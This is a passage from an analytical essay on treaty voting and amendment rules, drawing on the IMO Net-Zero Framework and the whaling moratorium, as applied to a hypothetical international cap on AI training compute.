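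Treaties with soft majority rules had about three times as many amendments as those with hard vetoes. Part of the difference must come from how governments choose the rule, since those that expect to update a treaty often have reason to make updating easy. Size also matters, as the median treaty with a hard veto had 8 parties, against 38 for soft majority. Hard vetoes were more common in treaties that included the United States or Russia, while China's treaties tended towards soft majority, partly because China mostly joins large agreements. An AI treaty that began with the United States and China alone would be small and include the United States, and both features usually go with a hard veto.

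### The Net-Zero Framework, from approval to adjournment

In April 2025 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the Net-Zero Framework as an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution. Ships above 5,000 gross tonnage would have to meet a fuel standard that tightened every year or pay for their excess emissions. Saudi Arabia called for a vote, and the framework won 63 to 16, according to shipping researchers at UCL (2025). Approval needed only a simple majority. Many states abstained, and the United States was absent.

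Adoption was a separate step that, according to the IMO, required two-thirds of the votes cast by the 108 parties to Annex VI, not counting abstentions. The IMO called an extraordinary session for 14 to 17 October, and the United States campaigned against the framework in the months before it.

On the second day, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia considered the slower process appropriate for such a divisive measure. Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and EU states led the defence of tacit acceptance. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and India called the existing system crucial. The chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, concluded that most states wanted to keep tacit acceptance and sent the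 question to a drafting group. The group's text still contained both options, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

The committee never voted on them. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, describes how close it came to doing so before Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reported that it needed a simple majority, or 54 votes. India and China both voted to adjourn, India two days after defending tacit acceptance. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting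 fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

### Why the opponents adjourned

If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, 36 no votes would have defeated it. The opponents instead sought an adjournment, which needed 54 votes. Undecided governments probably found this easier to support, because it did not commit them against the framework. ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026) counted 15 states that voted for the draft in April and for the delay in October. In Lloyd's List's *What are the procedural options for the Net-Zero Framework?*, the academics Christiaan De Beukelaer and Beatriz Martinez Romera argued that only a handful of states would want to be on record as having killed the framework.

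The opponents also could not be sure of winning a vote on adoption. ENGINE found another 10 states that had supported the draft in April and abstained in October. Together with the 15 that switched and the 49 that voted against adjournment, they bring the framework's possible supporters to 74. If the other 42 states that voted to adjourn had all voted no, the framework would have received 64%, just short of two-thirds. But only the 108 parties to Annex VI may vote on adoption, so at least eight of these 116 states could not have voted. If those eight were all opponents, the framework would have passed with 69%. This count may overstate support, since some of the 15 may have changed their minds for good.

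A simple majority could adjourn the session before the adoption vote, so supporters needed half of the votes to keep it open and then two-thirds to adopt the framework. Adjournment left the existing rules in force, as a failed adoption vote would have. But the framework remained formally approved, so states that had voted for delay could still call themselves supporters.

### The second deferral

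The IMO planned to reconvene the extraordinary session after a year. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the committee set the date as 4 December, subject to confirmation at its regular session that week. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that on 30 November the regular session was extended to include Friday 4 December. The extraordinary session did not reopen, and there was no vote on adoption. In 2025 opponents had needed a majority to prevent that vote. By December 2026 the vote would take place only if the committee confirmed the date, so inaction was enough to stop it.

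*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said member states were looking for a compromise and that forcing a decision could complicate implementing the rules later. The states agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027 in place of the framework approved in 2025.

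The outline is weaker than the original framework. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), it replaces two sets of emissions targets with a single curve that splits in two at some later date, and it leaves the numbers open. Ships that miss their targets could invest in decarbonisation projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this. As with the aid crossings into Syria, the side that needed a decision moved towards the side that did not. Most states, including the EU's members, China and Brazil, still backed the original framework.

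The new timetable puts entry into force in 2029 and the first compliance period in 2030, and it appears to assume tacit acceptance. De Beukelaer and Martinez Romera pointed out that a substantially changed text needs a new approval and then an adoption vote six months later. If the committee approved the new text in April 2027 and adopted it that October, 16 months of tacit acceptance would end in February 2029, while explicit acceptance would have no end date.

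### What each acceptance rule gave the opponents

The dispute over acceptance would have mattered only after a successful adoption vote. The two rules have almost the same blocking threshold, but they require different states to act.

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A party that does nothing | Counts as accepting | Counts as not accepting |
| Number of the 108 parties that can block | 36 that object | 37 that do not accept |
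| Share of world tonnage that can block | 50% that objects | About 47% that does not accept |
| Earliest entry into force | 16 months after adoption | Six months after enough parties accept |

The parties to Annex VI together hold about 97% of the world's tonnage, so if parties with more than 47% fail to accept, the others cannot reach the required half.

If all 16 states that voted no in April had been parties, blocking the measure under tacit acceptance would have required 20 more parties to object. Each would have had to object formally, within ten months, to a measure that two-thirds of those voting had just adopted. Under explicit acceptance, the 16 would have needed 21 others to do nothing. Between 1966 and 1973, inaction by enough states blocked every amendment to the SOLAS convention, although nobody was campaigning against those amendments.

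Counting tonnage gives a few ship registries much more weight than their number would. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have 46.5% of the world's shipping capacity, according to a campaigner quoted by ENGINE. That figure is only a guide, because it measures deadweight tonnage and MARPOL counts gross tonnage. By that figure, the three would fall 3.5 points short of blocking the framework with objections. If they simply did not accept it, the remaining parties would have about half a point to spare, and one more slow registry could hold up the framework.

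De Beukelaer and Martinez Romera called a framework adopted under explicit acceptance a "zombie", because states could vote for it and then let it die without opposing it. BIMCO noted that the draft contained fixed dates, with the first monitoring year starting on 1 January 2028, and that under explicit acceptance some of these could pass before the rules had legal force.

Article 16 does not state what majority the committee needs to choose explicit acceptance. IMO committees make ordinary decisions by simple majority. If this choice counts as an ordinary decision, a simple majority could remove the silence rule from an amendment that needs two-thirds to pass. That would have been a serious risk for the supporters in October 2025, when a majority was willing to adjourn. Drafters who want a silence rule to last should specify the majority needed to set it aside.

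### Whether silence amounts to consent

Opponents argue that silence rules can bind a state that never agreed. A small foreign ministry may miss a deadline, or its government may stay silent because a powerful state wants it to. Explicit acceptance usually requires domestic procedures, often involving parliament, which tacit acceptance lets a government skip by doing nothing. At the IMO, the United States called tacit acceptance a tactic to stifle debate on an unprecedented proposal.

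The usual reply is that states accepted the procedure when they joined the treaty and remain free to object. This reply is strong under MARPOL, because a single state can refuse an amendment for itself even when it cannot block the amendment for others, and any party can declare in advance that an annex amendment will not bind it without its express approval. A government that wants a parliamentary vote can therefore have one without delaying the other parties, but it loses control over what they do.

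The argument from prior agreement is weaker for Montreal adjustments, where a party's only consent is its original decision to join a treaty with that rule in it. It also does not settle which rule the IMO should have used in 2025, because the parties to MARPOL had agreed to both tacit and explicit acceptance. Supporters of tacit acceptance could cite more than fifty years of practice, and the United States could cite the text of Article 16.

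Pressure on governments does not clearly count against silence rules either. De Beukelaer and Martinez Romera wrote that the United States had reportedly threatened IMO members before the vote to adjourn, especially vulnerable states in the Caribbean, Africa and the Pacific. A silence rule makes it harder for a powerful state to block a change with threats, because it must get 36 governments to object publicly. Under explicit acceptance, it need only persuade 37 to delay a decision. If the powerful state wants the change, a silence rule helps it, because frightened governments will not object.

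The objection is strongest when a change differs in kind from what the parties expected when they joined. BIMCO, which wants to keep tacit acceptance, acknowledged that the framework was nothing like MARPOL's usual adjustments because it would collect vast sums from shipowners. Several delegations argued in 2026 that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI, although the IMO's legal division had advised that the parties could include them. A new number in an existing annex is much closer to what the parties agreed to.

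A compute cap is that kind of number, but a large enough change to the cap could make the treaty a different one. Drafters could apply the silence rule only to small changes. In the five-state example, the panel might be able to tighten or loosen the cap by up to half a step a year unless two states objected, and any larger change would need four votes. E would then know before signing that staying silent could let the cap move by at most half a step in any one year.

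## When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

Changes of half a step a year accumulate because a treaty usually carries each new cap over as the default for the next vote. A vote therefore decides both the current cap and the cap that will apply if the parties later disagree. The one-vote setter formula covers only the first. States that look further ahead may vote against a cap they would like this year because they could not get rid of it afterwards.

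### When a simple majority can always change its mind

In *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs*, Baron (1996) modelled a legislature that decides by simple majority on something like a pension programme. The programme it last enacted stays in force until a majority replaces it. The programme can grow or shrink from one session to the next, but over time it settles at the level the median legislator prefers.

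Suppose the five states need three votes to change the cap, which starts at 24. Each year a lottery decides which state proposes, and each state considers only the coming year's cap when it votes. If E proposes first, it can get 28, because C prefers 26 and so finds 28 no worse than 24. If A proposes next, it can move the cap back to 24. But C never accepts a cap further from 26 than the existing one, so once B or D has proposed, the cap stays within one step of 26. When C proposes, the cap moves to 26 and stays there.

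Under the four-fifths rule, a cap set anywhere between 25 and 27 stays there rather than moving toward the middle, so a state that dislikes it may have to live with it for years.

### A cut that D would like and still refuses

Suppose again that an accident lowers every ideal point by two steps, but everyone expects the fear to pass within a year. Someone proposes cutting the cap from 26 to 25.

| State | Ideal point during the scare | Effect of the cut this year | Effect in each later year |
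|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | gains 1 | gains 1 |
| B | 23 | gains 1 | gains 1 |
| C | 24 | gains 1 | loses 1 |
| D | 25 | gains 1 | loses 1 |
| E | 26 | loses 1 | loses 1 |

If the states considered only this year, the cut would pass by four votes to one. But when the scare ends, A and B can keep the cap at 25 by voting against any return to 26. C and D would then gain 1 this year and lose 1 in every later year. With one later year, the gain and loss cancel out. With two or more, C and D both vote no, and the cut fails by three votes to two, although four of the five governments prefer the lower cap this year.

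Impatience leads D to accept the cut only if it is extreme. If the treaty has no end date, D must give each year at most half the weight of the year before. Doubt about whether the danger will pass also does little to make D accept. Suppose ten years remain after this one, and D will learn next year whether the danger is permanent. Accepting now gains D 1 this year in either case. If the danger is permanent, the states can still make the cut next year, so D gives up only this year's gain by refusing now. If D accepts now and the danger passes, it loses 1 in each of the ten remaining years. D should therefore accept now only if it is at least 90% sure that the danger is permanent.

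The states could undo a deeper cut more easily. A cap of 24 lies outside the core once the scare is over, so four states would vote to return to 26. But B prefers 25, and if a proposal of 25 passes first, the cap stays there.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, illustrate the same problem with government budgets. In a recession, every party may want to raise public spending temporarily. Fiscal conservatives may still vote against the increase because they expect their opponents to veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. In a boom, those who favour spending may refuse cuts for the same reason.

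The model has two players and two policies, left and right. Preferences shift every period, and the policy changes only if both players agree. In one example, both players favour the right-hand policy on average, one clearly and the other only very slightly. Their preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote for opposite policies 77% of the time.

The second player slightly prefers the right-hand policy on average, but it votes for the left-hand one more often than its preferences justify. It does this because the existing policy matters only when the two players disagree, and whenever they disagree, the second player is the one that prefers the left. A player's bias depends on its position relative to the others. D wants a cap that is fairly strict compared with the largest training runs so far, but it votes like an opponent of caps because three other parties want a stricter one.

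The refusals also reinforce each other, because a player that expects the other to refuse more often expects any policy to last longer, and so has more reason to refuse one it might later dislike. Dziuda and Loeper show that when the players' preferences are far enough apart and the players are very patient, the result is complete gridlock, even if both want the same change in some periods.

### Why easier tightening can prevent a cut

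*Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (Dziuda and Loeper 2018) finds that this kind of strategic refusal grows with the degree of consensus the rules require and with the volatility of the policy environment. A larger required majority thus gives more states the power to refuse a change, and gives each of them more reason to, because the change would be harder to reverse.

Under simple majority the problem can disappear. If three votes were enough in both directions, C, D and E could restore a cap of 26 after the scare, so C and D would accept the cut. But if only E could make proposals, it would use the cap of 25 to win C's vote for 27. A, B and C would foresee this and refuse a cut that all three wanted.

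Drafters worried about AI might prefer a ratchet, a rule under which three votes can tighten the cap but loosening it still takes four. During the scare, A and B would then need only C's vote to tighten the cap. But C would refuse, because it could not undo the cut afterwards. The ratchet would therefore prevent a cut that a simple majority rule would allow.

The US Congress has a similar rule for budgets. A provision needs a simple majority if it leaves the deficit unchanged or reduces it, and 60% of the votes if it increases spending or cuts revenue. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that this rule may hinder deficit reduction, because opponents of a spending cut know how hard it would be to reverse. They derived this prediction from their model and did not test it against budget votes.

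### Conceding early and refusing an improvement

A state that proposes may also give up something now to protect its position later. Suppose the cap is 28, only E may propose this year, and only A may propose in every later year. If E proposes nothing, the cap stays at 28 this year, but A then wins D's vote for 26. If E proposes 27 now and the others accept, A can never move the cap, because D and E will both refuse. E then loses 1 every year, instead of nothing this year and 2 every year after, so conceding is better for E if there are at least two later years.

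Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, call this "stepping forward to keep back". Their example is the Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a British Conservative government gave many working-class men the vote. On one reading, this early concession put off further reform for nearly 20 years.

In the basic model, only the proposer looks ahead. If A, B and C look ahead too, they should reject E's offer, although each of them prefers 27 to 28. If C accepts 27, it loses 1 every year. If C rejects it, C loses 2 this year and nothing afterwards, because A will move the cap to 26. A group that wants a strict limit may therefore have good reason to vote against a weak one.

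Some campaigners have opposed modest reforms because they feared these would make larger ones harder. In 1969, left-wing members of the British Labour party helped defeat their own government's plan to weaken the hereditary members of the House of Lords. Michael Foot, who led them, feared that reform would give the chamber more legitimacy and a longer life. In 2009, a coalition of American climate groups opposed a cap-and-trade bill partly because the public might conclude that Congress had solved the problem. Buisseret and Bernhardt chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't show how common such reasoning is. The climate groups were also worried about losing public attention, which is a different obstacle from a veto.

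Supporters of a first AI treaty would face the same dilemma. They might accept a cap of 26 as a starting point, but if the cap carried over by default and changing it required four-fifths approval, it would stay at 26 until D changed its mind.

### Cuts that expire

Making a change temporary is one remedy for strategic refusal. If the cut to 25 lasts one year and the cap then returns to 26 automatically, C and D gain 1 during the scare and lose nothing later. Both vote yes, and the cut passes four to one.

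The end date need not match the length of the scare. A two-year cut in response to a one-year scare leaves C and D no better or worse off, so they would still accept it. A longer cut would fail unless they expected the scare to last. Drafters could start with a short emergency cut, such as 30 days, and let the parties extend it as they learn more.

When an expiring cut ends, the old cap of 26 returns, whereas the UN's authorisation of aid to Syria left nothing in place when it expired. E would have to put up with one year at 25 but could not use the expiry to abolish the limit.

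Governments already make some decisions that do not become the next default. Dziuda and Loeper note that the United Kingdom repeals its income tax and votes on it again every year, and that an American tax surcharge during the Vietnam War had a two-year limit. More than half of US federal spending continues by law until Congress changes it, while about a third falls to zero each year unless Congress renews it. In Dziuda and Loeper's model, players vote for what they currently want when past votes cannot change the default.

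Dziuda and Loeper prove that a default chosen to suit each set of circumstances always does at least as well as one carried over from the last agreement. But a single default for all circumstances can do worse if conditions change rarely, because the last agreement then usually still fits. In their examples, carrying over had only a small advantage even then.

An expiring cut also needs a new proposal and four votes to continue. If the danger persists but only E can propose an extension, E will let the cut expire. Drafters who want emergency cuts should therefore let any state, or a technical panel, propose one.

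The expiry date has to be in the text, because a general understanding that a measure is temporary does little to stop it from becoming permanent. The British government introduced the Barnett formula, which it uses to adjust public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as a temporary measure in 1978. According to Buisseret and Bernhardt, it was still in use in 2016.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

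The scare moved every ideal point down and then back up. Algorithmic progress only lowers the ideal points of states that care about what models can do, so its speed matters for any cap that carries over.

The threefold figure used so far is on the low side of recent estimates. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of a sixfold fall per year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, which is also about sixfold a year.

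In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits trends to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

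The table applies four of these rates to the five states under the four-fifths rule. The last column assumes that A holds the sole right to propose and has made no earlier change.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in ideal points | Time a cap of 26 stays stuck | Time until A can get 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 0.78 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
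| 10-fold | 1.00 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 1.78 | 7 months | 13 months |

Ho's guess of tenfold is the most useful figure for a treaty because it covers all training compute, as does the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft. But Ho describes the evidence as shoddy, since developers often don't publish their training compute, and he notes that a critic of one of his papers argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

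The rate affects how long the deadlock lasts, but at every rate the cap becomes a full step looser in effect before D agrees to tighten it. If A then waits until it can get 24, that cap will allow models as capable as those 26 allowed when the states signed.

A cap might also slow the progress that undermines it. Ho suggests that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations, such as the transformer, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, limiting the size of runs would also slow the fall in the compute needed. But progress from better training data would probably continue under a cap. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Models trained above the cap before a treaty came into force could help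 developers build strong models below it for years.

### Drift, decay and the right to propose

Political scientists call this kind of change policy drift (Callander and Krehbiel, 2014). The text of a rule stays the same, but changing conditions move its effect to the left or right. Callander and Martin (2025), in *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, report that in such models lawmakers act only when drift has carried a policy outside the range that vetoes protect, and that the further it has drifted, the further they typically move it back.

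The five states follow this pattern. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, and we measure each cap by the compute its best permitted model would have needed at signing. The cap of 26 is then equivalent to 27 after one year and 28 after two. If only A can make proposals and each state considers only the coming year when it votes, A can then bring the cap back to the equivalent of 26, and the cycle starts again. If A waits until the cap is equivalent to 30, it can get 24, the cap it most prefers.

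Waiting doesn't reduce A's long-run average loss, which is 2.5 either way, because A is under the loose cap first. But waiting raises D's average loss from 0.5 to 1.5. If E has the sole right instead, it does nothing until the cap is worth more than 28, and then resets it to 28 every year.

Callander and Martin contrast drift with decay, which makes a policy worse for everyone, whatever their politics. They mention twentieth-century copyright law, which is poorly suited to training language models on copyrighted texts. A compute cap could decay as well as drift. If compute became a poor guide to which models are dangerous, or if developers adopted training methods that the treaty's counting rules did not anticipate, A and E would both want new rules.

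Decay gives the proposer leverage even when the cap is in the core. Suppose every state loses 1 a year from outdated counting rules, and only E can propose a new text. E offers better rules together with a cap of 27. B loses 2 if it accepts and 2 if it refuses (1 from the existing cap and 1 from the outdated rules), so E gets its looser cap. If each state loses 2 from the outdated rules, E gets 28. If A had the sole right to propose, it could use the same decay to get 25 or 24. This is another reason to keep the vote on the cap separate from the vote on the rules.

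In earlier work, Callander and Martin found that decay alone lets a permanent setter move a policy all the way to its ideal point. Their new model adds an opposition that can block a repair and then win power because voters blame whoever is in office. The setter now makes many small concessions when decay is slight, and recovers ground in large jumps when decay is severe. Their main example is a 2024 US border bill that would have given Republicans much of what they had long asked for. Republican senators blocked it after Donald Trump said passing it would help Joe Biden win re-election.

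A treaty has no voters who can transfer the right to propose from E to A. The closest equivalent would be a rule that replaces a conference's chair after a failed vote. Such a rule would give the chair's opponents a reason to defeat proposals, even repairs that every state wanted.

### Letting the cap follow an index

Governments often deal with drift by linking a policy to a statistic. Dziuda and Loeper mention unemployment and social security benefits, which in many countries rise automatically with inflation. A treaty could lower its cap each year by the latest estimate of algorithmic progress. A failed vote would then leave the cap's effect unchanged, whereas the effect of a fixed cap would weaken over time.

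The states would probably have to agree on such an index when they sign. Once a fixed cap is in force, D benefits from its drift, because the cap passes through the level D prefers. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year and A corrects the cap every second year, D loses an average of 0.5 a year, compared with 1 under an index that held the cap at its original strength. E would also lose an extra 0.5 a year under the index, and together D and E could block it.

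An index also has to be roughly right. If the treaty assumes a threefold yearly fall and the real figure is tenfold, the cap will be ten times too loose in less than two years. If the figures are reversed, it becomes too tight just as quickly. A panel that updates the estimate every year would keep the errors smaller, but published estimates vary so widely that the panel could move the cap a long way while staying within their range.

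Even an accurate index eventually lowers the limit too far for inspectors to enforce. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. If an index lowered the upper limit tenfold a year, it would reach the lower one in two years. After that, inspectors would have to look for illegal runs among those the draft leaves unmonitored. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable at some point if progress continued, for example if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

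For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some of these restrictions to hold AI progress back for more than a few months, but expects them to be hard to verify, especially in classified programmes. If restrictions cut efficiency gains from tenfold to twofold a year, a fixed cap would take more than three years, rather than one, to loosen by one step, and a deadlocked vote would do much less damage.

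## Leaving, opting out and side payments

A written default applies only to states that remain in the treaty and obey it. Each state also has an outside option, which is what it could get by leaving, opting out of a decision, or acting alone. A state compares a proposal with the default when it votes, but if it loses, it compares the new rule with its outside option to decide whether to comply.

### E votes no and stays

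When the cap had lapsed and the states valued the lapse the same as a cap of 30, A had the sole right to propose and could pass a cap of 24 over E's objection.

Now suppose E can leave. Outside the treaty it would train at 28, the level it likes best, but the other four would stop trading chips with it, which E considers as bad as a cap three steps below 28. A cap of 25 is equally bad for E, so it stays. It leaves if the cap is any tighter.

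| A proposes | What E does | Largest run anyone carries out | A's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Votes no and leaves | 28 | 4 |
| 25 | Votes no and stays | 25 | 1 |

A therefore proposes 25. E has gained a step without winning a vote or having a veto in the treaty.

A makes this concession only because E's departure would hurt A. If E had too few chips to train above 24, A would propose 24 and let E go. A state that owns many AI chips, or is home to the largest developers, can have a veto in practice that the treaty doesn't give it. When the states divided votes by their share of chips, E had 35 of the 100. Giving each state one vote removes E's voting advantage, but E's chips mean that its departure would still hurt A.

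The threat to leave favours states that want a looser cap. A could leave too, but it would still want to train at no more than 24, so the other states would lose little if it left.

A good enough outside option can move even a cap that is in the core, without any change in the states' ideal points. Suppose the cap stays at 26 after a failed vote, and E now makes its own chips, so it loses only 1 by leaving. It loses 2 by staying, so it will leave unless the cap is raised. The other states all prefer a cap of 27 to E leaving and training at 28, so they raise the cap to 27. E then loses 1 whether it stays or leaves, and it stays.

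### Acting alone to get round a veto

States that want a tight cap need a different outside option. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) models a superpower that bargains with veto-holding states but can also act without them, alone or with an ally. This ability lets the superpower reach agreements that the others would otherwise veto, although usually not the agreement it likes best.

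Suppose the five states decide by unanimity and the cap has lapsed, with no cap again treated as a cap of 30. A cannot get a cap tighter than 26, because E would rather have no cap than a tighter one. But suppose A makes equipment that every chip factory needs, and could stop anyone from training above 25 by restricting exports. A would lose the equivalent of two steps from the lost trade, and each of the others half a step. Restricting exports would leave A with a total loss of 3, compared with 6 under no cap, so the others should expect A to do it if the vote fails.

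All four now compare A's proposal with export restrictions instead of with a race. A proposes 24.5, and they accept because each is exactly as well off as under the restrictions. Without the outside option, E would have vetoed 24.5.

The others must believe that A would act. If E thinks A is bluffing and vetoes the proposal, A restricts exports, and every state ends up worse off than if they had agreed on 25 and kept trading. Voeten also found that doubt about whether the superpower would act can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid. E has reason to doubt A, since A would make the same threat even if it couldn't bear the cost.

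### Why unanimity can be best when nobody enforces the vote

Most international organisations cannot force a government that loses a vote to carry out the decision. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, asked which voting rule works best in that case. In their model, a joint action benefits every member, but only if all take part. Before voting, each member privately learns whether its cost is lower or higher than the benefit. A compute cap is similar to the extent that one state training far above it can undo everyone else's restraint.

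In the two-country example, the benefit is 1, the low cost is 0.5 and the high cost is 1.2. With the same numbers and five members, the action is worth taking if at least two members favour it, because those two gain 0.5 each and the other three lose only 0.2 each. If someone could enforce the result, the best rule would therefore require two votes of five.

If there is no enforcement and the members vote only once, each of the three losers does better by refusing, and the action fails. The five members can then act together only when they are unanimous.

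Repeated votes can lead the losing members to comply, because refusing would put future cooperation at risk. Suppose each member is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, they vote once a year, and a single refusal ends cooperation for good. With these numbers, the two-vote rule is worth about 0.17 a year to each member, more than ten times as much as unanimity. A loser saves 0.2 by refusing, so it complies only if it values each year at least 55% as much as the year before. If the members are less patient than that, unanimity is the best rule they can sustain.

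"Patience" here includes how likely a government is to remain in the organisation and how often the organisation makes decisions. Maggi and Morelli therefore expect majority voting in organisations with stable governments and frequent votes. They also expect it where members usually agree, even though unanimity would block fewer decisions there. In their model, an organisation that handles both large and small matters can do best with unanimity for the large ones and majority voting for the rest, which supports requiring broader agreement for big changes to a cap than for small ones.

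The model assumes that no member knows which side it will be on in future votes, but E knows it will oppose nearly every proposal to tighten the cap. It has less to gain from continued cooperation than the model's average member, so it would refuse sooner.

### The whaling ban

The Schedule to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) lists catch limits, seasons and sanctuaries. The International Whaling Commission, in which each member has one vote, can amend the Schedule by a three-quarters majority of those voting. An amendment takes effect after 90 days unless a government objects, in which case the others have at least 90 more days to decide whether to object too. The amendment then binds every member except those that objected, whereas under MARPOL enough objections can stop an amendment for everyone.

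A ban on commercial whaling failed in 1981 by 16 votes to eight, with three abstentions (Reuters, 1981). It needed 18 of the 24 votes cast. The next year, with ten more governments taking part, it passed by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions (EBSCO, *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*). Seven of the eight states that still had whaling industries voted no. If two of the abstaining governments had also voted no, the ban would have failed again.

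The ban is a catch limit of zero for commercial whaling, starting with the 1985–86 season and continuing "thereafter". The International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) also required the Commission to assess the effects by 1990 and consider other limits. The limit has no expiry date, however, and stays at zero until three-quarters of those voting choose another number. A little over a quarter of the votes, which could keep commercial whaling legal before 1982, has since been enough to keep it banned. If the zero limit had needed renewal in 1990, the whaling states, which lacked a blocking minority in 1982, could have ended it by finding a few more allies.

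The whaling states have since come closer to a majority than to three-quarters. In 2006, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban "no longer necessary" (Herro, *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*). A resolution needs only a simple majority, but changing the catch limit would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018, a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial hunting got 27 votes, with 41 against, but needed 51 to pass (The Canary, 2018). The most recent attempt, a draft resolution from Antigua and Barbuda on the "sustainable use" of whales, never came to a vote because another Caribbean state withdrew it on the last day of the October 2026 meeting (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

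The three-quarters rule also blocks opponents of commercial whaling. They have wanted a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the 1990s, and taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) reported that the proposal failed again at the same meeting. It narrowly failed in 2024 even though members voted 37 to 12 for a resolution on commercial whaling proposed by the ban's supporters, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

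#### Three ways out of the ban

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the zero limit in time. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983 and Japan did so in stages in 1987 and 1988. Norway and Russia have kept theirs, so the limit does not bind them. Norway hunts whales commercially and still has a vote in the Commission.

Iceland voted against the ban but did not object in time, so the limit applied to it. It left the convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation declaring that it did not accept the zero limit. It promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland has relied on it to set commercial quotas since 2006, according to the Animal Welfare Institute (2018). Iceland spent ten years outside the convention before claiming an exemption that Norway had obtained by objecting. A treaty that bars late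 objections should therefore specify whether a state can leave and rejoin on new terms.

Japan kept hunting under permits that the convention lets governments issue for scientific research. After its proposal failed in 2018, it gave notice just before the 1 January deadline for leaving the following June. The Government of Japan's *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020) described the proposal as a substantial compromise and concluded from its defeat that members with different views on whaling could not coexist in the Commission. Japan lost its vote when it left. From July 2019, it allowed commercial hunting of three species in its own waters, and it ended its research hunts, including the one in the Antarctic.

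The other members did not offer Japan a looser limit to persuade it to stay. They were in the same position as A when E has few chips. They could keep the ban everywhere else while Japan hunted in its own waters, and many of them had wanted its Antarctic hunt to end.

Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), which campaigns against whaling. They did so under objections, Iceland's reservation, research permits and, later, Japan's non-membership. The agency also credits the ban with preventing the extinction of several species of great whale. A limit with exemptions can work for whales because the harm grows with the number killed, so every state that complies reduces it.

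A compute cap may not work that way if the main danger comes from the largest training run. Suppose the treaty copied the whaling convention and a cap of 24 passed. E would object, train at 28 and remain a member. A would lose 4, the same as if E left. But E would probably lose less by objecting than by leaving, because the others would find it harder to justify cutting off trade with a member that had used a right in the treaty. E would then accept no cap tighter than the one it prefers, and the other states would lose the penalty that kept E at 25.

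### Exit clauses in place of vetoes

States that expect to lose votes can ask for protection before they join. In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) studied the founding treaties of international organisations created between 1945 and 2005 and argued that a veto and a right to leave are substitutes. Their research summary, *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, reports how often the treaties contain an exit clause.

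| How the organisation decides | Treaties with an exit clause |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | 41% |
| Majority, one vote per state | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 77% |

In the 1944 negotiations over the International Monetary Fund, the Western powers wanted votes weighted in their favour, and smaller states feared that later decisions would go against them. An adviser to the US State Department argued that a right to withdraw would protect the small states, because the large ones, knowing the small ones could leave, would use their votes with more restraint.

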